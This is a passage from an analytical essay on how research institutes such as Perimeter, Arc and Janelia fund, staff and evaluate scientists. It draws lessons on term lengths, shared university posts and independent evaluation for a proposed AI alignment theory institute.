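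Prestige could also account for some of the gain, since scientists may cite a paper more readily once its author has a famous appointment. Another study co-authored by Azoulay measured this effect using papers that HHMI investigators had published just before their appointments, when the programme's money could not have improved the work. Bob Grant reported in *The Scientist* that those papers received 12% more citations than expected. The increase was larger for papers in new areas or lower-profile journals. An effect of this size could lift some papers into the top 1%, but it is unlikely to explain a near doubling.

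Later work supports part of the explanation but does not repeat the comparison. *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* (Azoulay, 2023) covered 103,164 cycles of NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. It measured risk in four ways, including how far a scientist had moved from earlier topics and how much the work differed from what others were doing. On each measure, the riskiest tenth of grants had a renewal rate 6 to 11 percentage points lower than the safest tenth. This fits the idea that frequent project reviews push scientists towards safe work. But nobody had checked the four measures against expert judgement, and the data did not show whether scientists without a renewal had been turned down by the NIH or had never applied.

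Azoulay was still calling for randomised trials in 2023. In one of his proposals, the NIH would pick some grant-holders at random and tell them at the outset that their grants would last one to five years longer than planned. The trial would be expensive but need little extra administration. Because chance would decide who got the extra years, the trial would separate the effect of time from that of talent.

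### Organisations with repeated discoveries

HHMI's programme funds individuals, so it leaves open whether some organisations are better places to make discoveries. Hollingsworth (2002), in *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science*, investigated this question through case studies in about 200 research organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. He defined a major discovery in biomedicine as one that led to a new way of thinking about an important problem and was useful to scientists in many fields. He identified these discoveries mainly by prizes, including the Nobel and Lasker prizes, and by near misses, such as work that received ten Nobel nominations in three different years.

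The relatively small Rockefeller University in New York made the most discoveries. Hollingsworth found that organisations with repeated discoveries tended to hire scientists with broad interests and could move quickly into new areas. They had a moderate variety of disciplines, and people from different fields talked often, over meals as well as in seminars. Their leaders could see where science was heading and criticised work rigorously without discouraging people. These organisations also chose their staff and subjects without having to satisfy outside authorities or the standards of one discipline. A hybrid institute gives up some of that independence whenever a university department has a say in its appointments.

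Unlike most admirers of famous institutes, Hollingsworth also studied organisations with excellent reputations that had rarely made a major discovery. If those organisations lacked the features he describes, a good reputation alone cannot explain the pattern. But they were still successful, so his comparison does not account for institutes that failed and were forgotten.

Hollingsworth's findings also depend on judgements that are hard to make without knowing the outcome. A director whose institute won several Nobel Prizes will seem to have understood where science was heading, while an equally thoughtful director whose bets failed will not. Variety may matter partly by definition, since he counted only discoveries that were useful across many fields. Hiring people with broad interests is also a form of selection, so the same scientists might have made their discoveries at another institution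 with enough money and equipment.

His list is therefore more useful as a source of ideas than as proof. An alignment institute could reasonably try mixing complexity theorists with learning theorists, as Resolution intends to, and check whether they get results together that neither group would have reached alone.

### Four questions to ask of any institute

Anyone judging an institute should ask whom it hired, how much it spent per head, what would have happened otherwise, and who did the evaluation.

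To judge the hiring, an evaluator needs to compare each researcher's work with their own record from before the move, not with the field's average. Alignment theory has no agreed measure of progress, and citations are a poor substitute. Experts could instead rate each recruit's best work from the years before and after the move, without knowing which was which. Resolution's staff will bring results and ideas they developed at AISI and Timaeus, so a fair assessment would credit Resolution only with what they do beyond those.

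Cost per researcher can differ greatly between programmes. According to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*, the 19 investigators whom HHMI appointed in 2018 were to receive roughly $8 million each over seven years, or more than $1.1 million a year. The average R01 grant in 2007 paid $225,000 a year in direct costs, though many scientists hold more than one.

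Dividing the same money among more researchers often produces more. *Big Science vs. Little Science* estimates that the best article by a researcher with twice the average funding attracts 58% more citations than the best article by a researcher with average funding. But two researchers with average funding cost the same in total, and the most cited article from the pair drew more citations than the richer researcher's best. Two small grants also yielded 20% more high-impact articles than one large one. These figures come from researchers who already held grants of different sizes, so they do not show what would happen if a funder changed the size of someone's grant.

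How productive a program looks can depend on the measure. The NIH's Pioneer Award gives selected scientists up to five years of flexible funding. Nintil describes an evaluation of 35 winners in which 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by the winners and several comparison groups. They rated the winners' papers well above those of similar scientists with R01 grants. Yet for the same money, a random selection of R01 grants would have produced about twice as many papers. The evaluation could therefore support either kind of grant, depending on whether a funder wants a few outstanding results or a broad base of work.

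An institute for theorists can be expensive even though it needs no laboratories. Resolution's base grant is $108 million, and it hopes to employ 40 to 80 people. That is $1.35 million to $2.7 million per person over the life of the grant, including computing. The Alignment Project had £27 million for 60 projects, an average of at most £450,000 each. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Alignment Project's grants do not cover a researcher's whole time, but Resolution's results should be good enough to justify the difference.

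The hardest thing to find out is what would have happened without the institute. About 80% of scientists rejected for the Pioneer Award carried out at least part of their proposed research anyway, and 24% carried out all of it. An institute that claims credit for everything its researchers do ignores the possibility that they would have done some of it elsewhere.

Sometimes a comparison arises by accident. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) compares laboratories that all had their R01 grants renewed, though some received the new money more than 30 days late. Over 20% of grants renewed between 2005 and 2018 were delayed this long. Since the NIH had approved every laboratory in the comparison, differences between them are less likely to reflect talent than the differences between HHMI's investigators and prize-winners are.

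To prepare for this question, a new institute can record which candidates narrowly missed out on its first appointments and follow their careers. This would give it the runners-up that Azoulay and colleagues lacked. When two candidates seem equally good, it can draw lots. An institute with a few dozen researchers would still learn little from its own data, because the estimates were uncertain even with 69 investigators. Several institutes and grant programmes would have to keep the same records and combine them.

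The evaluator's independence matters because institutes tend to publicise favourable accounts. The Santa Fe Institute reported that Hollingsworth had named it as a model alongside Rockefeller and the Salk Institute. In a Web of Stories interview, a speaker from the Neurosciences Institute recalled Hollingsworth saying on a visit that the institute embodied what he had found. His praise may be deserved, but readers are unlikely to hear from the institutes he did not admire. Leaders of HHMI wrote the main assessment of Janelia. By contrast, the Kauffman Foundation and the US National Science Foundation supported the comparison of HHMI's investigators with NIH-funded scientists, although HHMI's administrators explained to Azoulay and colleagues how they chose people.

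A funder will have trouble finding independent judges of alignment theory, because many of the people qualified to assess an institute have worked with its staff or compete with it for money. The funder could include mathematicians and computer scientists from outside the field, who can at least judge whether a theorem is deep or difficult. It could also mix the institute's papers with others from universities and small nonprofits and remove the names before sending them to reviewers. Some reviewers would still recognise the work because the field is so small, so the funder should also ask them whose papers they think they are reading.

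## Sharing a post with a university at the Perimeter Institute

Of the six institutes, Perimeter is the most like what an alignment theory institute would be. Theoretical physicists need time, colleagues and some computing, but no laboratories. Perimeter employs some of its researchers outright and shares others with universities, so a founder can compare the two arrangements within one institute. The Canadian government has funded it since 2002 and requires regular evaluations in return.

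### Full-time and associate faculty

In 2024/25 Perimeter had 27 full-time research faculty and 20 research associate faculty whom it shared with seven Canadian universities, according to the Perimeter Institute's *Faculty and Associate Faculty*. The balance has hardly changed since 2020/21, when Perimeter had 25 full-time faculty and 21 associates.

Perimeter's full-time faculty are also adjunct professors at surrounding universities, with full rights to supervise doctoral students there, according to KPMG's *The Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics Final Evaluation Report* (2016).

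Associate faculty are university professors who spend part of their time at Perimeter, and the two institutions recruit them together. In the University of Waterloo's *Tenure Track Faculty Position in Machine Learning for Mathematical & Quantum Physics*, the applied mathematics department and Perimeter sought an assistant professor who would start in July 2024, belong to the department and spend 50% of their time at Perimeter. Applicants had to send both teaching and research statements, and the department's chair handled enquiries. For the post in the University of Waterloo's *Tenure-Track Faculty Position at the Intersection of AI, Theoretical Physics*, which starts in July 2026, candidates could also write to Perimeter's deputy director. The department seems to lead the search, with Perimeter as its partner.

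Neither advertisement states how the salary is divided or who decides tenure. The 2026 post pays CA$130,000 to CA$160,000 a year and is a "joint appointment", which at Waterloo usually means a shared salary, so Perimeter probably pays part of it. But that usage applies to units inside the university, and a candidate would need to ask. Waterloo presumably decides tenure, under the same policy as for any other professor, since the person is a member of its faculty. Perimeter would then control only its own half of the arrangement.

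Anyone drafting a similar contract should settle who will pay the institute's half of the salary if the institute stops funding the post. The university might grant tenure to someone the institute no longer wants, or the institute might run out of money. The professor needs to know who would pay before accepting the post.

Bonoguore's *Three new appointments bolster mathematics, cosmology at Perimeter* shows what each side gains from a shared post. Will Percival, a cosmologist, left the University of Portsmouth for a new research chair at Waterloo. He planned to build a group there to work on galaxy surveys, and he wanted Perimeter's theorists nearby because observations are useful only if there are good theories to test. Ben Webster moved from the University of Virginia to Waterloo's pure mathematics department. He was studying how two kinds of algebra can describe the same quantum field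 theory, and physicists at Perimeter were approaching the same question through physics. Matilde Marcolli left the California Institute of Technology for the mathematics department in Toronto. She knew Perimeter as a visitor and had based a book on discussions there, but she also wanted to get away from growing hostility to science in American politics.

Marcolli had been a Distinguished Visiting Research Chair, a renewable three-year appointment for senior scientists who keep their permanent jobs elsewhere. Perimeter had 48 of these chairs in 2024/25 and uses the programme partly for recruitment. An institute learns much more about a future colleague from a few long visits than from an interview, and the visitor can find out whether the place suits them before moving.

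### Students at an institute that grants no degrees

Perimeter reaches students through the universities' degree programmes. Perimeter Scholars International, a one-year master's programme that Perimeter houses and runs in partnership with Waterloo, supported 25 students in 2024/25. Lecturers come from Perimeter and from other universities and laboratories, and the students receive full financial support. In 2016, six postdoctoral-level fellows guided the students, with help from graduate teaching assistants. If that number has not changed, there is about one fellow for every four students. Each student also does a short research project under a Perimeter researcher or a professor from a nearby university.

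The master's programme also helps with doctoral admissions. A supervisor who has watched someone work through hard problems for a year can judge their promise better than one who has only grades and references. KPMG describes the programme as a source of doctoral candidates for both full-time and associate faculty, though some graduates go to other universities.

Perimeter gives resident doctoral students, who earn their degrees at partner universities, extra financial support and a place to work, whether their supervisor is an associate or full-time faculty member. Perimeter also invites advanced doctoral students from around the world for stays of three months to a year, partly to find future postdoctoral researchers. Postdoctoral posts normally last three years, and a few senior ones last five.

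Training is a small part of the budget. According to the Perimeter Institute's *Summary of Operating Costs*, research training cost CA$2.1 million of the CA$24.9 million the institute spent in the eight months to March 2025, or about 8%. Public outreach cost CA$3.2 million. Faculty time spent supervising students probably counts as research, so the true cost of training is higher. An institute that already employs good supervisors can evidently train students without founding a university. In exchange, it accepts the university's course requirements and examinations, and depends on the university to keep appointing its staff as adjuncts.

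### Private gifts and public money

KPMG added up everything Perimeter had received from its founding to January 2016. The total was CA$496 million, of which governments gave 53.5% and private sources 46.5%. KPMG also calculated that each federal dollar had come with CA$2.56 of other funding, and presented this as a sign of economy. But its yearly figures reveal that the mix had changed a great deal:

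| Source | Up to 2011 | 2012 to January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | CA$89 million (23%) | CA$50 million (45%) |
| Provincial government | CA$83 million (21%) | CA$44 million (40%) |
| Private donors, foundations and sponsors | CA$214 million (55%) | CA$16 million (15%) |

Most of the private money came early. After 2011, each federal dollar came with about CA$1.20 of other funding, nearly three-quarters of it provincial. These figures exclude investment income, so they understate how much the early gifts were still paying for. Federal support cannot have attracted Lazaridis's founding gift, because he made it three years before federal funding began.

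Donors have since become more important again. In the eight months to March 2025, governments contributed CA$13.7 million and private gifts and grants CA$8.6 million. The Perimeter Institute reports CA$90 million in commitments to its private fundraising campaign. Its researchers also win competitive grants, but the institute counted only CA$1.4 million in new ones in 2024/25, so their work does not depend on these grants. Some outside money funds a particular subject. The Simons Foundation announced in *New Simons Collaboration Explores Defects in Physics* (2026) that Jaume Gomis of Perimeter would lead a collaboration on nonlocal observables, physical quantities that belong to a line or surface instead of a single point.

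In the latest round of public funding, Ontario committed CA$36 million over three years and the federal government CA$34.4 million over five, the Perimeter Institute announced. The federal money comes through a new programme, the Strategic Science Fund, and averages CA$6.9 million a year from 2024 through 2029. Between 2012 and 2017 the federal government provided CA$10 million a year, according to the *Evaluation of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2017) by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that manages the federal funding.

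Ontario now provides nearly two-thirds of the annual public money under these two agreements, and its agreement ends in 2027. So although Perimeter is about 25 years old and has a worldwide reputation, it still has to renegotiate much of its income every few years, while a tenured professor may stay for thirty. Its endowment reduces some of that risk, and so do the universities, since an associate would still be a professor at Waterloo or Toronto if Perimeter's funding collapsed.

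### What the evaluations found

Perimeter hired KPMG for the 2016 evaluation because its federal funding agreement required an independent one. KPMG interviewed eight of the nine members of Perimeter's scientific advisory committee, a panel of outside scientists, and 13 donors and other partners. It also ran five online surveys. Replies came from 85 of 296 researchers (29%), 81 of 386 trainees (21%) and eight of 13 partner institutions. Perimeter compiled the recipient lists for these three surveys.

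Of the researchers who replied, 94% thought that Perimeter supported cutting-edge research to a great or very great extent, and 76% rated its research environment above those of other institutions where they had worked. They gave their highest rating to the freedom to pursue new ideas. But people who replied may like Perimeter more than those who did not. Most respondents also benefited from it through a salary, a visit or a stipend, and researchers who left because they were unhappy would be less likely to appear on a list of current researchers.

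The most direct evidence on shared posts comes from the eight partner institutions, which rated Perimeter's ways of working with them on a scale from 1 to 5. Associate faculty received an average of 4.6, affiliates (professors at Canadian universities with a standing invitation to visit) 4.0, and visits by Perimeter's own faculty 2.7. One partner wrote that the programme had enabled an appointment that would otherwise have been impossible. Universities evidently like sharing a permanent colleague, since the arrangement brings them a stronger professor than they might attract alone, possibly for less than a full salary. This doesn't establish that the professor does better research.

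KPMG's evaluation also contains some evidence that is not opinion. Nearly half of the postdoctoral researchers who left between 2011 and 2015 had already found faculty posts, which the advisory committee considered almost unheard of. A citation ranking led by a researcher at the Max Planck Society, a German network of research institutes, put Perimeter second in the world in theoretical physics, behind the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Both results depend heavily on recruitment. Perimeter competes with Harvard and Princeton for researchers, and many of its postdoctoral researchers would have had good careers anyway.

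The government's 2017 evaluation added little, because KPMG carried it out too and reused its earlier findings on performance. KPMG conducted seven new interviews, three with Perimeter's managers, two with board members and two with government officials who managed the funding.

ISED's own evaluation branch carried out *Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics and the Institute* (2021). It also assessed the Institute for Quantum Computing, which Lazaridis established inside the University of Waterloo. The evaluators conducted 45 interviews across the two institutes. For Perimeter, they also collected surveys from 31 faculty and 81 students and postdoctoral researchers, and reviewed documents, finances and performance data. They acknowledged that many interviewees helped run the institutes or benefited from them directly, and tried to correct for this by checking each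 finding against at least three other kinds of evidence. This check is weaker when some of the other evidence comes from surveys of the same people.

According to ISED (2021), Perimeter drew effectively on Canadian and international talent because it could cross-appoint researchers. The interviewees could not identify a better way to fund it than the mix of public and private money. Barss quotes this finding with approval in *Perimeter Institute earns top marks for relevance, performance, and efficiency*, on Perimeter's website. But people who work for an institute, advise it or collaborate with it have little reason to look hard for alternatives.

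Neither KPMG's surveys nor the department's show whether associates do better work than they would have done in an ordinary post. KPMG's survey of researchers combined associates with full-time faculty, affiliates, visitors and postdoctoral researchers. An evaluator could run a better test with Perimeter's records by comparing the change in each associate's work with the change in the work of someone the same department hired at about the same time without Perimeter's help. With only about 20 associates, the result would be rough, but it would be more informative than asking partners whether they are satisfied.

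### The costs of serving two institutions

A contract that splits a professor's time between Perimeter and a university should fix the number of courses and committees, because half of a person's time is hard to measure and a percentage alone does not protect it. Suppose a professor normally spends 40% of the week on teaching, 40% on research and 20% on committees and administration. If the department halves all three to make room for Perimeter's half, research rises to 70% of the week, with 50% at the institute and 20% at the university. If the department agrees to the split but leaves the professor's courses and committees unchanged, those duties still take 60% of the week. Adding Perimeter's 50% makes 110%, so the professor either works longer or gives the institute less time than promised.

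The two institutions may also reward different things. One of Perimeter's advisers told KPMG that the institute encourages researchers to use their imagination and doesn't make them worry about how many papers they publish. An associate without tenure can't rely on that, because the university's tenure committee will look at publications and teaching. Until they get tenure, associates may have less freedom than their full-time colleagues at Perimeter.

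Hiring for a shared post is slower because it has to follow the university's calendar. For both Waterloo posts, the department wanted applications in January for a start in July. That is quick by academic standards, but if the search fails, the institute may have to wait another year. An institute that hires only its own staff can recruit at any time.

The two institutions also have to agree on a candidate. If each would accept a quarter of a strong shortlist, and their judgments were independent, only one candidate in sixteen would suit both. The odds are much better in physics, because a physics department and a physics institute value similar work. The further an institute's subject is from the department's, the closer the odds come to one in sixteen.

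An institute that hires only through departments will therefore struggle to support a subject that departments do not value. Perimeter was able to support quantum foundations, the study of what quantum mechanics implies about reality, because it also had posts of its own. Advisers told KPMG that until fairly recently the subject looked like something of a career dead end, and that most comparable institutes do not separate it from quantum information. A university department would have had little reason to risk a permanent post on it. Perimeter gave it its own group, which the advisers called prescient because new experimental results in quantum information had made the subject more credible. The advisers were describing a bet that succeeded, but an institute that is free to ignore departments will also make some that fail.

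### Feynman's complaint

Contrary to these objections, the American physicist Richard Feynman thought that teaching helped research. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he felt sorry for the theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study, who had no classes to teach and could think all day. He thought that every theorist sometimes runs out of ideas, and that those at the institute could then do nothing but feel guilty, because they had no students asking questions and no experimenters to talk to. Feynman found that teaching gave him something useful to do when research was going badly, and that students' questions often led him back to problems worth thinking about. The institute once offered him a post split equally with Princeton University to meet his objection, but he stayed at Cornell.

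Feynman's complaint is relevant to Perimeter's full-time posts, since ISED's evaluators found that minimal teaching and administration set the institute apart from a university. Perimeter does have master's and doctoral students, and the nearby Institute for Quantum Computing tests some of its theories, but there are faint signs of both problems Feynman described. The advisory committee noticed that a few postdoctoral researchers who were less confident or had no ideas of their own could feel isolated in the independent culture, and it recommended that faculty spend more time with them. In KPMG's survey, 32% of researchers worked with experimenters or took part in scientific exchanges, compared with 48% before they joined Perimeter. Some respondents wanted the institute to hire experimental faculty.

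Feynman was generalising from his own temperament, and he was an unusually gifted teacher. The institute he pitied came first in the ranking that placed Perimeter second, so its theorists were productive, although that may partly reflect whom it could hire. Perimeter's researchers told KPMG that time for research was among the features that had contributed most to their work. A reasonable compromise is a small amount of teaching that researchers can't easily avoid, such as one course a year and a few students. Associates have this by contract, and an institute with its own master's programme can ask the same of its full-time staff.

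Alignment theorists may need the teaching that comes with a shared post more than physicists do. Much of their difficulty lies in definitions. A class of mathematicians new to the subject will quickly find a definition that does not make sense, while a group that talks only to itself may stop noticing flaws like that.

### Split posts for alignment theorists

Perimeter's arrangement works partly because its partner universities can judge theoretical physicists. It has 20 associates after some 25 years, even though most large universities teach its subject. An alignment institute would start with far fewer departments able to assess its candidates, and the number would depend on the branch of the field.

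Learning theory is the easiest field for a shared post, since statistics and computer science departments already employ people who work on it. The 2026 post at Waterloo and Perimeter covers "AI and its mathematical and physical foundations", which could suit a learning theorist interested in alignment. A complexity theorist could assess the theorems behind debate. Heuristic arguments are newer, but specialists in probability or complexity could check the mathematics. Agent foundations is the hardest because it combines mathematics with philosophy, and each department may think the work belongs in the other.

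Even if a department doesn't reject an alignment theorist, it may appoint them because it likes their other work, and then award tenure on the strength of that work. Over five or six years, a sensible assistant professor will do more of whatever the department rewards. The institute could end up paying part of the salary of a good learning theorist who thinks about alignment one day a week, and it may take a long time for anyone to notice because the person is productive.

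A university post would nevertheless protect researchers better than anything a young institute could offer. If Resolution's only funder withdrew, its staff would have to look for new jobs, whereas a tenured associate would lose only the institute's half of the post. For the same reason, the university will hesitate to promise a lifetime salary when its partner's money runs out in a few years. An endowment would address that concern. At an annual payout of 4%, paying half of a CA$160,000 salary would require CA$2 million, before pensions and other benefits.

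Tenured mathematicians can often do without a split post because they can take leave, as Tsimerman did. Leave lets a professor work full-time on alignment for a term or a year without the department having to assess the field. But leave is temporary, and it does not help researchers who do not yet have a university post.

For most junior alignment theorists, Perimeter's full-time faculty posts are the better model. The institute would employ the theorists itself and ask a nearby computer science or mathematics department to make them adjuncts. The department would then have to decide only whether they can supervise a thesis, not whether to employ them for life. The institute could reserve split posts for people whom a department would hire for their mathematics alone and who have already spent a long visit at the institute working on alignment.

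Adjunct appointments would also suit the students. Their examiners could check the theorems in a thesis without agreeing that they make AI safer, and the students would graduate in mathematics or computer science. If alignment theory lost its funding or took a direction they disliked, they would have a degree that other employers recognise.

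## How long to fund researchers at the Arc Institute and Janelia

An institute that employs its own theorists, as Perimeter does with its full-time faculty, has to decide how long to promise them a salary. Arc and Janelia both make long-term appointments and pay for the research themselves. Arc funds its core investigators for eight years at a time to study what they like, and lets them keep a university post. Janelia chooses the subjects, hires people to work on them for a decade or so, and expects nearly everyone to move on afterward. Janelia has the longer record, and in June 2026 its leaders decided to close both of its main research programmes less than halfway through their planned terms.

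### Arc's eight-year appointments

The Arc Institute's founders were Silvana Konermann, a biochemist at Stanford; Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at Berkeley; and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. They had worked on Fast Grants, which gave researchers money quickly early in the COVID-19 pandemic. When Arc launched in December 2021, it announced that donors would contribute more than $650 million.

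In one open search, the Arc Institute invites faculty of any rank at Stanford, Berkeley and UC San Francisco to apply, and it employs the successful candidate. Each investigator has a guaranteed annual budget for a laboratory of up to 18 people, according to the Arc Institute's *Arc's Scientific Community*. Arc can also choose a researcher first, and a university department can then give that person a faculty post, according to Stanford University's *Stanford collaboration with Arc Institute*.

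An Arc investigator may be a tenured professor whose whole salary comes from Arc, which is the reverse of the split post at Waterloo. Tenure protects that person only if the university agrees to pay the salary if Arc does not renew the term, so a candidate would be wise to get that agreement in writing.

Arc also supports professors who stay at their universities. Its innovation investigators receive $200,000 a year for five years to spend as they see fit, and Arc may renew the award. They can also use Arc's equipment. The Ignite award is a one-time gift of $100,000. In 2025 Arc chose seven innovation investigators and 15 Ignite winners (Arc Institute, 2025). Together these awards come to $8.5 million, about a tenth of what Arc spent in 2024, and Arc will pay most of it over five years. The awards give Arc ties to 22 university laboratories. But $200,000 a year is less than the average NIH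 R01 grant paid in 2007, so laboratories that relied on grants before will still need them.

By late 2025 Arc had 14 laboratories. Nine belonged to core investigators, up from five in 2023, three to science fellows, who start a small group soon after their doctorate, and two to innovation investigators working in Arc's own building. ProPublica's *Arc Research Institute*, a summary of Arc's tax filings, lists revenue of $122 million and spending of $82.8 million for 2024. Arc had assets of $184 million and liabilities of $83.7 million, a difference of about $100 million. That would cover a little over one year at the 2024 rate of spending, and even the full $650 million would last less than eight. Donors may have pledged more than they have paid so far, but Arc can keep its eight-year promises only if they keep giving.

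The work that the Arc Institute lists for its investigators includes a paper on bridge RNAs, molecules that guide an enzyme to join chosen pieces of DNA. Its larger Virtual Cell Initiative uses AI to model how cells behave. The Arc Institute (2025) describes the initiative as "decade-scale" work and won support for it from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. Arc therefore combines investigators who choose their own subjects with at least one large project that the institute directs and raises money for separately.

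It is too early to tell whether the eight-year term helped to produce any of this. An investigator who joined at the launch will finish a first term around 2030, so Arc has probably not had to decide whom to renew. Four of the nine investigators joined in 2024 or 2025, and HHMI's investigators took four or five years to outperform similar scientists. Konermann and Hsu also held faculty posts before they founded Arc, so some of their laboratories' work at Arc would probably have happened anyway.

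### Janelia's terms and project teams

HHMI built Janelia on the idea that organisations behind repeated breakthroughs share traits that others can copy, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*. Gerald Rubin, Janelia's founding director, drew heavily on the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, where he had taken his doctorate. Research there was funded internally, groups were small, and Nobel laureates did experiments all day. He told Ross Cagan in *Building genetic tools in Drosophila research* (2016) that American scientists, who depend on renewing their grants, often follow the funding agencies' wishes instead of their own instincts. He also thought Janelia might suit only about 5% of scientists.

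Janelia takes no government grants. According to an undated Janelia flyer, HHMI spent about $130 million a year on it, and it had roughly 600 employees. Group leaders do not teach, and HHMI expects them to do experiments themselves, which is possible only if they supervise few people. In 2019 the 41 laboratories had 190 people in total, an average of fewer than five each. Rubin and O'Shea believe that a new leader with two colleagues is equivalent to a typical university group of five, because the leader has time for research and shared facilities do much of the technical work.

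The table sets Janelia's terms beside Arc's.

| Post | Length of term | Group the institute pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Arc core investigator | Eight years, renewable | Up to 18 people |
| Arc science fellow | Five years | Up to four people |
| Janelia group leader | Five years, then five more after a review | Two scientists, then four |
| Janelia senior group leader | Seven years, renewable once | A small group |

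About a third of the group leaders in each subject are senior, and they help to recruit and mentor the others. In a recent call for applicants, Janelia offers new group leaders the same ten years, with a review at five years.

Because nearly everyone leaves Janelia, HHMI funds their move. At the end of the second term, a group leader can compete for a "transfer ticket", an appointment as an HHMI investigator at another institution. Group leaders who do not pass the ten-year review get two years of transition funding, which Rubin and O'Shea put at about $1.5 million in 2019. A senior group leader who fails to win a ticket gets roughly three years of their annual budget. This money gives other institutions good reason to recruit them. The ticket also lets HHMI decide that a line of work no longer belongs at Janelia and still fund the scientist who led it.

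Some work is too big for small groups. Janelia found that its laboratories could invent new tools but often could not turn them into something that thousands of other scientists could use. It therefore set up project teams of professional staff, each led by a project scientist with advice from group leaders and senior managers. One team improves protein sensors that light up when a nerve cell is active. Its members are mostly protein engineers, although neuroscientists use the sensors. By 2019 other scientists had cited the three main papers on one family of sensors more than 3,600 times. Rubin and O'Shea think such teams are rare in universities because careers there depend on individual publications and grants.

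### What Janelia's founders say they learned

Rubin and O'Shea concluded that Janelia did not need to offer tenure to recruit excellent scientists, and many of its recruits gave up tenure elsewhere to come. This is good evidence that some excellent scientists will accept term appointments, but weaker evidence that the terms did not hurt Janelia's recruiting, because it leaves out people who declined or never applied. The recruits also had HHMI's wealth behind them and a chance of continued HHMI support when they left. An institute with one donor and no endowment could offer the same number of years and still find tenured professors unwilling to move.

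Janelia was pleased with the group leaders it hired straight after their doctorates, but such people rarely put themselves forward, so it had to seek them out. It also found that it generally could not change how people preferred to work once they arrived. Rubin and O'Shea therefore recommend describing the culture plainly and hiring only those who actively want it. This applies to theorists at least as much as to biologists. A mathematician who has worked alone for twenty years may like the idea of a collaborative institute but still work alone after joining one.

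They also learned that, unless managers pushed back, people at Janelia gradually put more effort into keeping successful programmes going and documenting their own achievements, and less into risky or shared work. Janelia's distance from universities did not prevent this.

The term appointments themselves probably contributed. Someone who will need a job elsewhere in a few years has to impress people who look at author order, and the most useful member of a large collaboration may be listed in the middle. Rubin and O'Shea acknowledge this tension. Janelia tries to offset it by explicitly crediting help given to other groups when it hires, reviews performance and allocates resources. The transition funding also helps, since a group leader who leaves with money depends less on a conventional record. Tenure would remove the problem more completely, but it would mean keeping the same people for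 decades.

Rubin and O'Shea judge whether Janelia was worth its cost by whether it has done work that nobody else would have done in the same period, which they call the "deletion test." They are confident that it has, mainly because HHMI's university investigators seldom built tools for others or took on large collaborative projects. When HHMI decided to create Janelia in 2001, the alternative under discussion was to expand that group from 300 to 360 investigators.

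The test addresses the right question, but the first people to apply it were Janelia's director and HHMI's president. The wide use of Janelia's tools shows that they were valuable, but not how long the world would otherwise have waited for something similar. Rubin and O'Shea concede that the tools' importance would take another decade to become clear, and would even then be hard to compare with that of ordinary university research.

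Sixty investigators may also be too low a bar. On the terms of HHMI's 2018 appointments, $130 million a year would have paid for about 110 investigators, not counting HHMI's other costs. Nobody has estimated what 110 more investigators would have discovered. The lost research would be considerable if HHMI's support helped each of them as much as Azoulay and colleagues estimated it helped the investigators they studied, although HHMI would have had to appoint candidates it ranked lower.

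### Research areas with an end date

In 2017 HHMI responded to the drift with a plan, described in Janelia's *About Us*, to develop each research area for about 15 years, long enough to attract outside interest, and then move to a new one. By then a successful area would have other funders and no longer need Janelia, and Janelia should give up on an area that had not succeeded. Rubin and O'Shea preferred to fix the end date in advance because they thought nobody could recognise the right moment to stop when it came. They chose 15 years because of the progress they had seen in the first 12. The campus would eventually have three areas, with one ending every five years, and about 60 group leaders instead of 45. Tool-building and theory would continue throughout, because any new subject would need them.

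The first steps went roughly to plan. Janelia began its first research area, Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, in 2019 to study how the brain makes thought possible. It formed the area from its existing neuroscience groups and chose the first leaders from among them, so the subject hardly changed. The second area came from an open competition. Janelia settled on 4D Cellular Physiology in October 2020 and planned 15 laboratories to study how cells are organised and communicate inside living tissue. It announced the first group leaders in June 2022, with the official start due that September (Janelia, 2022). Rubin and O'Shea had expected a third competition in 2024 or 2025.

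Instead, Janelia decided to close both areas. McMurray (2026), in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*, reported that Janelia would also phase out rodent research. It will now try to record whole-brain activity in *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult, and will build AI tools to help scientists design experiments and interpret the data. Janelia's leaders expect the number of scientists working on the fish to rise from about 10 to 100 or more, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). Six to eight rodent labs have to leave. They have about three years to finish their work and find new posts, and Janelia will give each lab leader an extra $1 million in transition funding. It offered some other groups the chance to switch to the new projects.

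Rubin, now Janelia's head of biology, told McMurray that both areas had first-rate investigators but had failed the deletion test, because the work would have happened without Janelia. He called the decision a "major course correction" to keep the campus on risky, interdisciplinary projects. To HHMI's credit, the test has real consequences. But Rubin had helped write the 15-year plan, and he had argued then that leaders cannot tell, at the time, that an area has stopped being worthwhile. Either he had been too pessimistic, or the leaders closed two programmes on a judgement he had thought unreliable.

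Two scientists who have to leave spoke to McMurray anonymously, for fear of retaliation. "All promises of long-term stability have been broken," said one, a group leader in neuroscience, who described being forced out after four or five years, which is long enough to set up difficult experiments but too short to turn them into papers. Those years seem to exclude the three years of notice, but someone who knows they must leave will spend much of that time looking for work. Janelia had also barred its group leaders from outside funding, so this one will compete for university jobs without the early-career grants that other candidates can show.

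HHMI may well have kept to every contract, since it can choose not to renew group leaders' five-year terms. But scientists gave up other options partly because they expected a 15-year programme to last 15 years and people who did well in it to get a second term, though no contract promised either. Because HHMI did not meet those expectations, these scientists will be harder to recruit next time, and so may people who only read about what happened.

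Outside neuroscientists disagree about the new direction. Kenneth Miller at Columbia, who had not heard of the fish before the announcement, thinks Janelia seems to have picked the right animal for learning how a nervous system produces behaviour. Nick Steinmetz at the University of Washington considers the project niche, of uncertain value, and a strange use of money when research funding is scarce. It is too early to know who is right, but the old plan at least spread the risk over three areas that would start and finish at different times, whereas the new one puts far more people on one project.

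### Long contracts when time may be short

Eight-year appointments do little harm to alignment research, even though many people in the field expect superintelligence within a few years. If a theorist starts an eight-year contract in January 2027 and superintelligence arrives in 2030, the theorist will have worked for three years without preparing for a renewal, and the five unused years will hardly matter. If superintelligence takes decades, the theorist will have had time for a hard problem.

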